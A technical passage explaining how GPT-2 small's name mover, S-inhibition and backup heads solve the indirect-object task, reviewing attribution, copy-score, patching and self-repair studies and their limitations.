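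They also built a version of the model without this problem, extending the method of Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one layer norm at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement. After 300 training steps, the model's loss on held-out web text was 3.08, compared with 3.10 for the original and 3.01 for a control that had the same extra training but kept its layer norms. The attribution error was 58% in the control and exactly 0 in the model without layer norms, which follows from the formula when $\sigma$ is constant.

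The 49% covers all 144 heads, many of which have nothing to do with names, and it concerns the logit of one token, so it is not an error estimate for the name mover heads. The IOI results use the difference between two logits, so the extra term grows only with the difference that the rest of the model produces. If that difference is 3 instead of 15, the same 1% change in $\sigma$ turns an attribution of 0.5 into a true effect of 0.47. The path patching experiment also recomputed the final layer norm, and the same three heads had large positive effects. Still, a direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small is an estimate, and small differences between heads may not mean much.

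### What later components do with the output

A projection onto the unembedding also leaves out what the rest of the model does with the head's output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an early case where this was seriously misleading. In a four-layer model, six of the eight heads in layer 2 together removed about 91% of head 0.2's output by writing its reverse. Direct logit attribution gave head 0.2 a large positive contribution and the later heads a large negative one, although the two mostly cancelled.

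For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", head 0.2 appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But the attribution stayed much the same when the head's input was replaced with unrelated text 300 times, so the head was not using the sentence. Other heads' high attributions changed a great deal under the same treatment. Janiak and colleagues, who ran this test, recommend trying prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching.

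The name mover heads do well on the first of these checks, since their scores depend on which name is in the prompt and how much they attend to it. But later heads 10.7 and 11.10, whose output depends partly on what the name mover heads wrote, cancel some of what 9.9 adds to the logit of "Mary".

How much of a head's effect a projection misses depends on the head's layer. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), the attributions of 1,600 heads in a larger model were almost uncorrelated with the measured effects of ablating them. The attributions did rank two heads in the last layer correctly, at 0.33 and 0.20 against measured effects of 0.63 and 0.31. But a head nine layers earlier had an attribution of only 0.05 and a measured effect of 0.27.

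In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a new model with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 small and measured how much of a component's output still points in its original direction at the end of the model. Output written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and output written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. The three name mover heads are all in the last third of GPT-2 small, so they are among the heads where the method should work best.

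Even in late layers, the projection isn't always a better guide than attention to which heads matter. Gema and colleagues ranked heads in six larger models once by attention alone and once by attention times write strength, then ablated the top heads of each ranking. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads lowered the fact-retrieval score from 0.401 to 0.148 with the attention ranking and to 0 with the combined ranking. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking was better at identifying important heads. Ablating its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the combined ranking. One possible reason is that a head's output may favour the answer only after an MLP has processed it, an effect that a dot product with the unembedding vector can't measure.

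## Do the heads copy any name they are given?

The correlation between attention and logit score was measured on only one kind of sentence and could arise without copying. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the weights by feeding names directly to each head's OV matrix and checking which tokens received the highest logits.

### The copy score

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
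2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on the name.
3. Apply the final layer norm and take the dot product with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary, which gives 50,257 logits.
4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of samples that pass. Writing $x_N$ for the vector from step 1 and $n$ for the number of samples,

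$$\ell_N(t) = W_U[t] \cdot \mathrm{LN}\left(W_{OV}\, x_N\right), \qquad \text{copy score} = \frac{\#\{N : N \in \mathrm{top}_5(\ell_N)\}}{n}.$$

Head 9.9's OV matrix compresses the 768 numbers that represent "Mary" into 64, then expands them to 768 again. In an invented example, the five highest logits then belong to "Mary", "Maria", "Marie", "Anne" and "Jane", and the sample passes because "Mary" is among them. If the five were "Maria", "Marie", "Anne", "Jane" and "Elizabeth", the sample would fail, even though the head would clearly have passed on something about the name.

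A head that only signals that some name comes next would score poorly, because it would write nearly the same vector for every name and the same five tokens would always rank highest. With 100 equally common names, at most 5% of samples could pass.

On 1,000 samples, all three name mover heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. If the tokens were ordered randomly, a given name would land in the top five about once in 10,000 tries, so even the average head scored far above chance. The names presumably came from the list of 100 used for the prompts. If so, many of the samples repeat a name.

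To test the negative name mover heads, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so that the tokens a head lowers most appear at the top of the list. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98% on this version of the test, compared with 12% for an average head. When they attend to "Mary", they lower the logit of "Mary" more than that of almost any other token.

A head that owed its correlation to positions other than the name's own would fail this test, because the test uses no other positions.

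### Why the test starts after the first MLP

The name's raw embedding, before any layer has run, is the obvious input but a problematic one. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) points out that GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The embedding of "Mary" is therefore also the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". If nothing changed it, the model would tend to predict the word it had just read, which is rarely the next word.

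Some early component presumably has to rewrite the embedding, and the first MLP is the main candidate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out this MLP alone, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Researchers often call a token's state after the first MLP its effective embedding, because later layers seem to get the token's identity from this state. The state still depends mostly on the token itself, since only the first layer's heads could have added information from other words.

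The knockout doesn't prove that the name mover heads in particular read this state, because removing the first MLP disrupts everything after it, including the heads that detect the repeated name. But we also avoid the raw embedding because a head that passed its input through unchanged would turn the raw embedding of "Mary" into a high logit for "Mary", and would look like a perfect copier. When we start from the effective embedding, the OV matrix has to convert the name from the form that later layers read into the form that raises its logit.

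Wang and colleagues' test applies both the first MLP and the final layer norm, but not every weight-based test does. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) describe the basic version as a product of only the embedding, OV matrix and unembedding. They list the other two steps as variations from different studies.

### What the score leaves out

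The copy score doesn't measure how strongly a head writes. In computing the score, the final layer norm divides the head's output by its own standard deviation, so making the OV matrix a hundred times smaller would change neither the top tokens nor the score. In the real model, the layer norm acts on the sum of all components' outputs, so a head with such a small output would have almost no influence. The evidence that 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 write strongly comes from path patching.

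The test also assumes that the head attends to a single token, but on IOI prompts about 40% of the three heads' attention goes to positions other than the indirect object, which adds other vectors to their output. The test doesn't use the QK matrix, so a head with a perfect score might never attend to a name.

Then there is the gap between the first layer and the tenth. If $x_{\text{early}}$ is the effective embedding and $\Delta$ is everything that later layers have added at that position before head 9.9 reads it, then, leaving aside the head's own layer norm,

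$$W_{OV}\,(x_{\text{early}} + \Delta) = W_{OV}\, x_{\text{early}} + W_{OV}\, \Delta .$$

The copy score covers only the first term. Suppose the first term pushes towards "Mary" with a strength of 20 and the second pushes against it with a strength of 15. The head would pass the copy test but copy at only a quarter of its apparent strength. The correlation test avoids this problem because it uses the head's actual output. The two tests complement each other fairly well, since the copy score shows that the weights copy names and the correlation test shows that the output on real prompts behaves as if they do.

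The prompts contain only common English first names that are single tokens. Elhelo and Geva tested names that the model splits into several tokens, but in GPT-2 xl, the largest model of the family, rather than GPT-2 small. They estimated from each head's weights how well it copies names, and correlated this with how well it copies them when the model runs. The correlation was only slightly lower for longer names, but much lower when the heads attended normally instead of only to the name. With attention restricted to the name, it was 0.97 for single-token names and 0.93 for 91 longer ones. With normal attention, it was 0.60 and 0.58.

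### Copying measured by eigenvalues

In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues tested for copying in another way. They studied small models that have attention heads but no MLPs, so they could use the raw embedding. Multiplying the embedding matrix $W_E$, the OV matrix and the unembedding gives a large table,

$$M = W_U^{T}\, W_{OV}\, W_E ,$$

with one row and one column for each token. The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the amount by which attending to token $s$ raises the logit of token $t$. A copying head should have large positive entries on the diagonal, where $s$ and $t$ are the same.

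Elhage and colleagues summarised this table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple $\lambda$ of the same mixture. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Their statistic is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a positive value means that tokens raise their own logits on average.

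An average over the whole vocabulary can hide how a head treats names. Suppose a head raises each of 100 names by 20 when it attends to them, but lowers each of the other 50,157 tokens by 0.1. The diagonal sums to about 2,000 − 5,016 = −3,016, so the eigenvalues would indicate that the head suppresses tokens on balance, even though its copy score for names could be 100%.

It can go wrong in the other direction too. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

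$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 2, so the statistic is 1, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

Elhage and colleagues do not consider their eigenvalue statistic a fully robust definition of copying. They also discuss checking whether a token is among the few tokens whose probability it raises most, which allows for variants of the same word that differ in capitalization or a leading space. The copy score is close to this alternative, with the number of tokens set to five and the inputs limited to names. It tests more directly whether the heads copy names, though the eigenvalues would be more informative about whether they copy words in general.

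### Many other heads can copy names

Elhelo and Geva extended the weight-based test to all the heads in a model. Their method, called MAPS, scores each head on 20 relations between tokens, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. For each pair in a relation, they look up the first token in the head's table and check whether the second is among the tokens the head raises most. Name copying is the relation that pairs each name with itself. For this relation in GPT-2 models, they accept only the highest-scoring token, which is stricter than accepting any of the top five. But a head needs to succeed on only 15% of the pairs for them to count it as implementing a relation.

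In GPT-2 small, all three name mover heads qualified as name copiers, and both negative name mover heads qualified as name suppressors. Another 21 heads also qualified as name copiers, including six of the eight backup name mover heads. (The main text gives 25 further heads with "similar operations", which may include some that suppress names.) At least 24 of the model's 144 heads, or one in six, therefore copy names by this standard.

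The 15% threshold is low, so some of these heads may copy only a few names. But head 8.11, which isn't in the IOI circuit, ranked the right name first for 88% of names. Elhelo and Geva then measured this head's output while the model processed actual text. On prompts of the form "This is a document about Mary", the output favoured the name in only 23% of cases. On a prompt that lists "John->John; Donna->Donna;" and then gives a new name and an arrow, it did so in 92% of cases.

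Head 8.11 has the same weights in both cases, but it probably differs in where it attends. Elhelo and Geva checked this explanation on the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified. When they forced these heads to attend to the name, the scores from the weights and from the running model correlated at 0.94.

Many heads in GPT-2 small could copy "Mary" if they attended to that name, so a high copy score does not set the three name mover heads apart. Those three are unusual in that, at the end of an IOI prompt, they attend to the name and write strongly enough to affect the prediction.

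Elhelo and Geva also tested whether name-copying heads are needed for copying. They asked GPT-2 xl to continue the list of names and arrows, which it did correctly 76% of the time. When they set the outputs of 133 name-copying heads to zero, accuracy fell to 0%. When they removed the same number of other heads at random, accuracy averaged 65%. This is good evidence that weights can reveal what heads do, but 133 is about a ninth of the model's heads, and the experiment doesn't show which of them were essential.

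### Do they copy anything besides names?

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 tokens, drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated once. In the second half, the model can predict each next token by finding where the current token occurred before and copying the token that followed it. They took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of the correct next token.

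Most of the name mover heads, including the backup and negative ones, wrote along this direction. The negative heads again made the right answer less likely. Very few tokens in such a sequence are names, and no sentence describes who gave what to whom, so these heads seem to take part in copying from context more generally. Wang and colleagues report this result for most of the heads as a group, so it is weaker evidence about any one head.

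Elhelo and Geva examined the heads' weights and found that each of the three name mover heads and the two negative ones implements many relations besides name copying or suppression. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads that copy names also map countries to their capitals or languages, and years to the following year. But heads may copy names better than other words. In GPT-2 xl, the best head for names ranked the right name first 92% of the time, compared with 52% for the best head for ordinary words.

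Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the outputs of the heads on ordinary text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. For layer 9 of GPT-2 small, about 21 features are active at a time. Since Kissane and colleagues joined the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer before training, each feature direction $d_i$ has one piece $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. They estimated a head's share of a feature from the length of its piece:

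$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}.$$

In the later layers, Kissane and colleagues found what they call name mover features, which greatly raise the logit of a name and draw on earlier mentions of that name in the text. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 contributed most to these features. A relatively large number of the first 30 features they picked at random were of this kind, and they suggest that name copying may explain a surprisingly large part of what late attention layers do. If so, the three heads' behaviour on IOI prompts is one instance of a common task, since names recur in most stories and news articles.

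For every head in the model, they also looked at the ten features with the largest share. They summarize 9.9 as "Copying, usually names, with some induction", which fits the result on repeated random tokens. Their list of notable heads doesn't include 9.6 or 10.0.

Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of heads have at least two different roles. For example, backup name mover head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and also helps complete web addresses. They confirmed both roles without using the autoencoder, by showing that ablating 10.2 increased the model's loss on each task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

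The features are less useful on the IOI task. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 9 to 11 with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the logit difference went up, but the model's overall predictions changed considerably. They suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name. Each of these features would be hard to learn because it would rarely be active. The name mover features are good evidence that 9.9 and 9.6 copy names in ordinary text, but they don't fully explain what these heads write on IOI prompts.

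Another approach is to break a single head into smaller parts. Any OV matrix is a sum of simple terms,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T},$$

where each term reads the input along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along another, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. Head 9.9 has at most 64 such terms, ordered from strongest to weakest. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found that the first and the seventh behave like detectors for the start of the text. Heads often attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to, so these terms might control what 9.9 writes when it has no name to copy, though this is only a guess. The copy score could not have revealed them, because it uses only names as input.

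Yamagiwa and colleagues examined which tokens a head's output can represent. Each head's output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace, so they centred every token's unembedding vector, scaled it to length 1, projected it onto that subspace, and listed the tokens whose projections were longest. For the name mover heads and related heads, these were mainly nouns. For backup name mover head 10.6, many were about politics, which agrees well with Kissane and colleagues' summary of that head, "Official titles".

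This method doesn't take into account what the head reads, so it can't distinguish copying a word from writing a related one. It also measures a length, which has no sign, so it can't show whether the head raises or lowers a logit. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried to identify the heads' roles by adding up their effects on token probabilities over a large collection of web pages, but the results were unclear. Most of the text was unrelated to the tokens a given head specialises in. They suggest that carefully designed inputs, such as IOI prompts, might work better.

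## Why do the heads attend to the indirect object and not the subject?

The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they give the right answer only if something steers their attention towards "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues traced this steering to the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8.

### Why they looked at the query

Earlier heads can affect a name mover head through its values, which determine what it copies, or through its keys and its query at END, which determine where it attends. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name mover heads appear to copy their input. They also set the keys aside, reasoning that IO comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little about the task.

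The architecture gives a stronger reason. No position in GPT-2 can receive information from later positions, so at "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause the model can't yet know which of them will give the drink. If the sentence went on with "Mary gave a drink to", both keys would be exactly the same, but the right answer would be John. Leaving normalisation aside, the difference between the two attention scores (the values before the softmax) is

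$$x_{\text{END}}^{T}\, W_{QK}\, (x_{\text{IO}} - x_{\text{S1}}),$$

and only $x_{\text{END}}$ depends on the second clause. Whatever switches the heads from one name to the other must therefore reach them through the query. This doesn't apply to S2, where the model has already seen the repetition, so the key there could still help the heads avoid the second "John".

Wang and colleagues then used path patching with the name mover heads' queries as the receiver. Patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) along this path significantly reduced the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name mover heads attended more to S1 and less to IO. The four heads attend from END mainly to S2, with an average attention of 0.51.

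### The token signal and the position signal

Wang and colleagues distinguish two signals that the S-inhibition heads could use to steer attention away from John. The token signal carries the name, so that later heads avoid "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the location of S1, so that later heads avoid that position whichever name is there.

In an ordinary prompt both signals favour Mary. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original prompts but replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on altered prompts. They combined three changes: using new random names, swapping the two names in the opening clause, and making the indirect object the giver. This produced six sets of prompts, including the original set. They let all later heads recompute, because the name mover heads in layer 10 and their backups respond to earlier heads.

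For each set, the table shows the names that the Mary and John sentence would have. The last column gives the prediction of a rule that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results.

| Names in the altered prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Peter … Peter gave | random | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
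| John and Mary … Mary gave | inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Peter and Anna … Peter gave | random | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The position signal matters more than the token signal. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the token signal, while inverting the token signal lowers it by only 1.78 or 2.17. When only the position signal is inverted, the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". When both signals are inverted, the name mover heads attend to S1 and copy it, and "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" normally does.

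The fitted rule is

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for random names. Across the six sets, the average error is 0.28, or about 8% of the original logit difference. (Wang and colleagues give 7%.) The rule gets every sign right, but all six of its predictions are too low. Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error to 0.10. One explanation for the constant is that the rest of the model still processes the original prompt, and some other route slightly favours IO regardless of what the S-inhibition heads write.

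The position signal doesn't seem to encode absolute position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference hardly changed (from 3.56 to 3.57). They expect the signal mostly encodes that distance. But a longer opening also leaves the order of the names unchanged, so the signal could equally encode whether a name came first or second.

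### Where the two signals come from

Wang and colleagues next patched into the S-inhibition heads' values at S2 and found significant effects from duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. All four attend to S1 or the token after it, so their output could contain the position of S1.

Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8%. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply most of the position signal and hardly any of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the token signal directly from S2, since the token there is "John".

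Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) help through the S-inhibition heads' keys, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads amplify the position signal. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through the values but have the opposite effect through the keys.

Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, or whether the duplicate token heads copy position information from the embeddings. It was also unclear how the output of the induction heads, which usually help to continue a repeated sequence, serves as a pointer to S1. They had no complete account of what either signal consists of.

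### Is the position signal a single direction?

If the position signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, one direction in the residual stream could carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such a direction using subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1. With $a$ for the activation on the prompt being run and $a'$ for its value on the other prompt,

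$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\, v .$$

The prompts used for patching differ only in the order of the names in the opening clause, so a successful patch should make the model favour the subject.

They found two candidate directions in the residual stream at END after layer 8. The first is the gradient of the name mover heads' attention scores, the direction that most strongly shifts their attention between the two names. They found the second with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They also ran DAS on the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. They tested the directions on names and a template that DAS had not been trained on.

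| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to S |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, only the part the name mover queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Layer 8 MLP, everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
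| The same, only the part that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

A value above 100% means that, on average, the patched model scores the wrong name higher than the correct one. The two residual stream directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, while random directions typically have less than 0.04. The S-inhibition heads write along the DAS direction.

The patch also corresponds to the fourth row of the earlier table, where the token signal is original and the position signal is inverted. In that row, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, a drop of 128%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but a single direction seems to carry about as much of the position signal as the full output of the four heads.

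### The subspace illusion

The MLP result is harder to interpret, because patching one direction had a sizeable effect while patching the whole layer had almost none. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions can't affect anything later. Some of these disconnected directions still vary with the order of the names. Other directions, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, could change the answer but hardly vary on real prompts. If a direction mixes the two, the patch picks up the difference between prompts from the disconnected part and writes it along the dormant part.

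They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply outputs its input:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third passes the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the value for $x = 5$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5. This is exactly what the network outputs for $x = 5$, even though neither of the first two units normally carries the input to the output.

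The last row of the table suggests that something similar happens in GPT-2 small, since most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these directions are real facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They point out that even $h_3$, which carries the input, is partly disconnected by this definition. If we remove the disconnected part and patch along what is left, the output in the example is 1.8 instead of 5. But if we rescale the remaining part to length 1, the patch gives 5 again, and so does the same test on the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the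 two directions in a network with a single output.

They also criticise the measure, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference (if the other name has the remaining probability) without changing the answer. They regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

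The dispute matters little for the name mover heads. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, changing the residual stream switched about 70% of answers as intended, while changing the MLP switched 4%. Both groups therefore agree that the heads can read the names' order from the residual stream after layer 8.

The signal is also spread over several heads. Wu and colleagues found that no single head in layer 8 could switch the answer, and that even 8.6 and 8.10 together switched less than 20% of answers. At layer 7, a single direction across all the tokens before END switched only 3%, which is hard to reconcile with tracing the signal back to S2. Perhaps the information at S2 has a form that one direction can't capture.

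### Signals between individual heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked in the weights for the connection between the S-inhibition heads and 9.9. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction, and measured how well these directions match what 9.9's QK matrix reads. One or two components stood out in each head, and 8.6's best component scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting one head's top component usually reduced the gap between 9.9's attention to IO and to S1 by 7% to 14%, although deleting 7.3's had little effect.

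Merullo and colleagues then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's output direction. Scaling it one way shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and scaling it the other way shifted attention away from the second, regardless of which was the subject. This vector comes from the weights and contains no information about the prompt, so the result is strong evidence that a position signal alone can redirect 9.9. Patching these directions between pairs of prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched 35% of the answers.

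In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects followed by the same list with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. They raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86% by setting three of the components according to the missing object's place in the list.

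Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, started from the receiving head instead. They split its QK matrix into 64 terms, so that its attention score for IO becomes

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_{\text{END}} \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_{\text{IO}}) .$$

In heads throughout the model, most of these terms cancel out, and the score comes from 20 or fewer, often only two or three. Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head writes along the directions of the remaining terms. With all 64 terms, many heads seem to contribute to the queries of 9.9 and 10.0. With only the important terms, 8.6 stands out for both, and 7.3 and 7.9 also show up for 9.9. On the key side, the directions that 9.9 uses clearly separate names from other words. The key therefore seems to mark a position as a name, while the query seems to determine which name the head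 selects.

They traced the whole circuit this way on 256 prompts. After they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads they found were in the original circuit, and they recovered 69% of the original circuit's heads. Removing the signals that head 10.0 reads made the model worse at the task, and strengthening them made it better.

This version of the method may miss some of the steering, because it explains only the score for IO. Suppose Mary and John both have a score of 4, and an S-inhibition head lowers John's to 1. Mary's score hasn't changed, but her share of the attention between the two names rises from 50% to 95%. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella therefore look for the signals without which a head would not have attended to a token. Their measure, given in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a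 poster on the same work, is the token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens. A drop in John's score raises this measure for Mary only slightly, because John is one of many tokens in the average.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced this measure with the attention weight after the softmax. Its traces for GPT-2 small on the IOI task have 154 connections on average, compared with 639 for the previous method. In an automated test, 63% of the signals fit a short verbal description better than chance.

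Franco and colleagues traced each prompt separately, so they could also compare prompts. They found that GPT-2 small's circuits differ greatly with the order of the names, and that the same heads receive different signals in different groups of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over both name orders, so their account of how the heads come to attend to Mary may combine more than one mechanism.

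## Why does the model still succeed when the three heads are removed?

Wang and colleagues knocked out heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small to check whether they had missed any heads that do the same job. To their surprise, the average logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 on a baseline of 3.56. If the model chose between "Mary" and "John" only through these three heads, knocking them all out should have left it unable to choose.

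Researchers call this effect self-repair. After an ablation, later components change what they write and make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect and Δlogit is the change in the model's final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

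### The second search

With the three heads knocked out, Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching search for direct effects on the logits. Several heads that had contributed only slightly became the main contributors. The negative name mover heads reduced the logit difference less than they had in the intact model, and one of them, head 10.7, increased it.

Wang and colleagues kept every head that changed the logit difference by more than 2% and did not already belong to another class. This gave eight heads, which they called backup name mover heads. They describe the choice as arbitrary, and say that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. In the intact model, the eight heads do four different things:

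| Backup heads | Where they attend from END | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mostly IO | the name of IO, like the name mover heads |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 about equally | both names |
| 11.2 | S1 more than IO | mostly the name of S |
| 9.7 | S2 | the name of S |

(The appendix of *Interpretability in the Wild* says that 9.7 "writes negatively", while the main text says that it seems to copy the subject. The two agree if "negatively" means towards S and away from IO.)

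The table describes the heads before the knockout, so it doesn't show why 11.2, which favours the wrong name, helps afterwards. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are also puzzling, because they are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so the knockout can't change the input or output of 9.0 and 9.7. Their direct effect could change only if later MLPs or the final layer norm treat the same output differently. So at most six of the eight heads can respond to the knockout by changing their output.

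### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. A model trained this way has to work with some activations missing, so it might learn heads that can take over for others.

But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which Google DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. The other attention layers' contributions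 hardly changed, while several MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their result doesn't show that single heads have backups. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time in several models, including the Pythia models, which also had no dropout in training. On a million tokens of Pythia's training text, they found that for many late heads, ablating the head changed the next token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. The size of this gap varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

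Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It might still make self-repair stronger in GPT-2 small, which one could test by training the same model with and without dropout.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained why the negative heads changed after the knockout. It found that head 10.7's main function on ordinary web text is to lower the logit of a word that earlier components predict and that already appears in the text. The head does this by attending to that word. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

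They checked both halves of this description in the head's weights. With $E$ for the effective embeddings of all tokens (their states after the first MLP), they computed two tables:

$$M_{OV} = W_U^{T}\, W_{OV}\, E, \qquad M_{QK} = W_U^{T}\, W_{QK}\, E .$$

The first table shows how each token's logit changes when head 10.7 attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit is among the ten that fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "that". The weights predict the head's behaviour on real text fairly well. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

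The second table shows where the head attends when the residual stream points towards a particular prediction. Each row stands for a predicted token and each column for a token in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is in the column for the same token. Because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the head might simply be matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with effective embeddings on both sides, and the match was much weaker. This suggests that the head responds to a token the model is predicting, rather than one it has just read.

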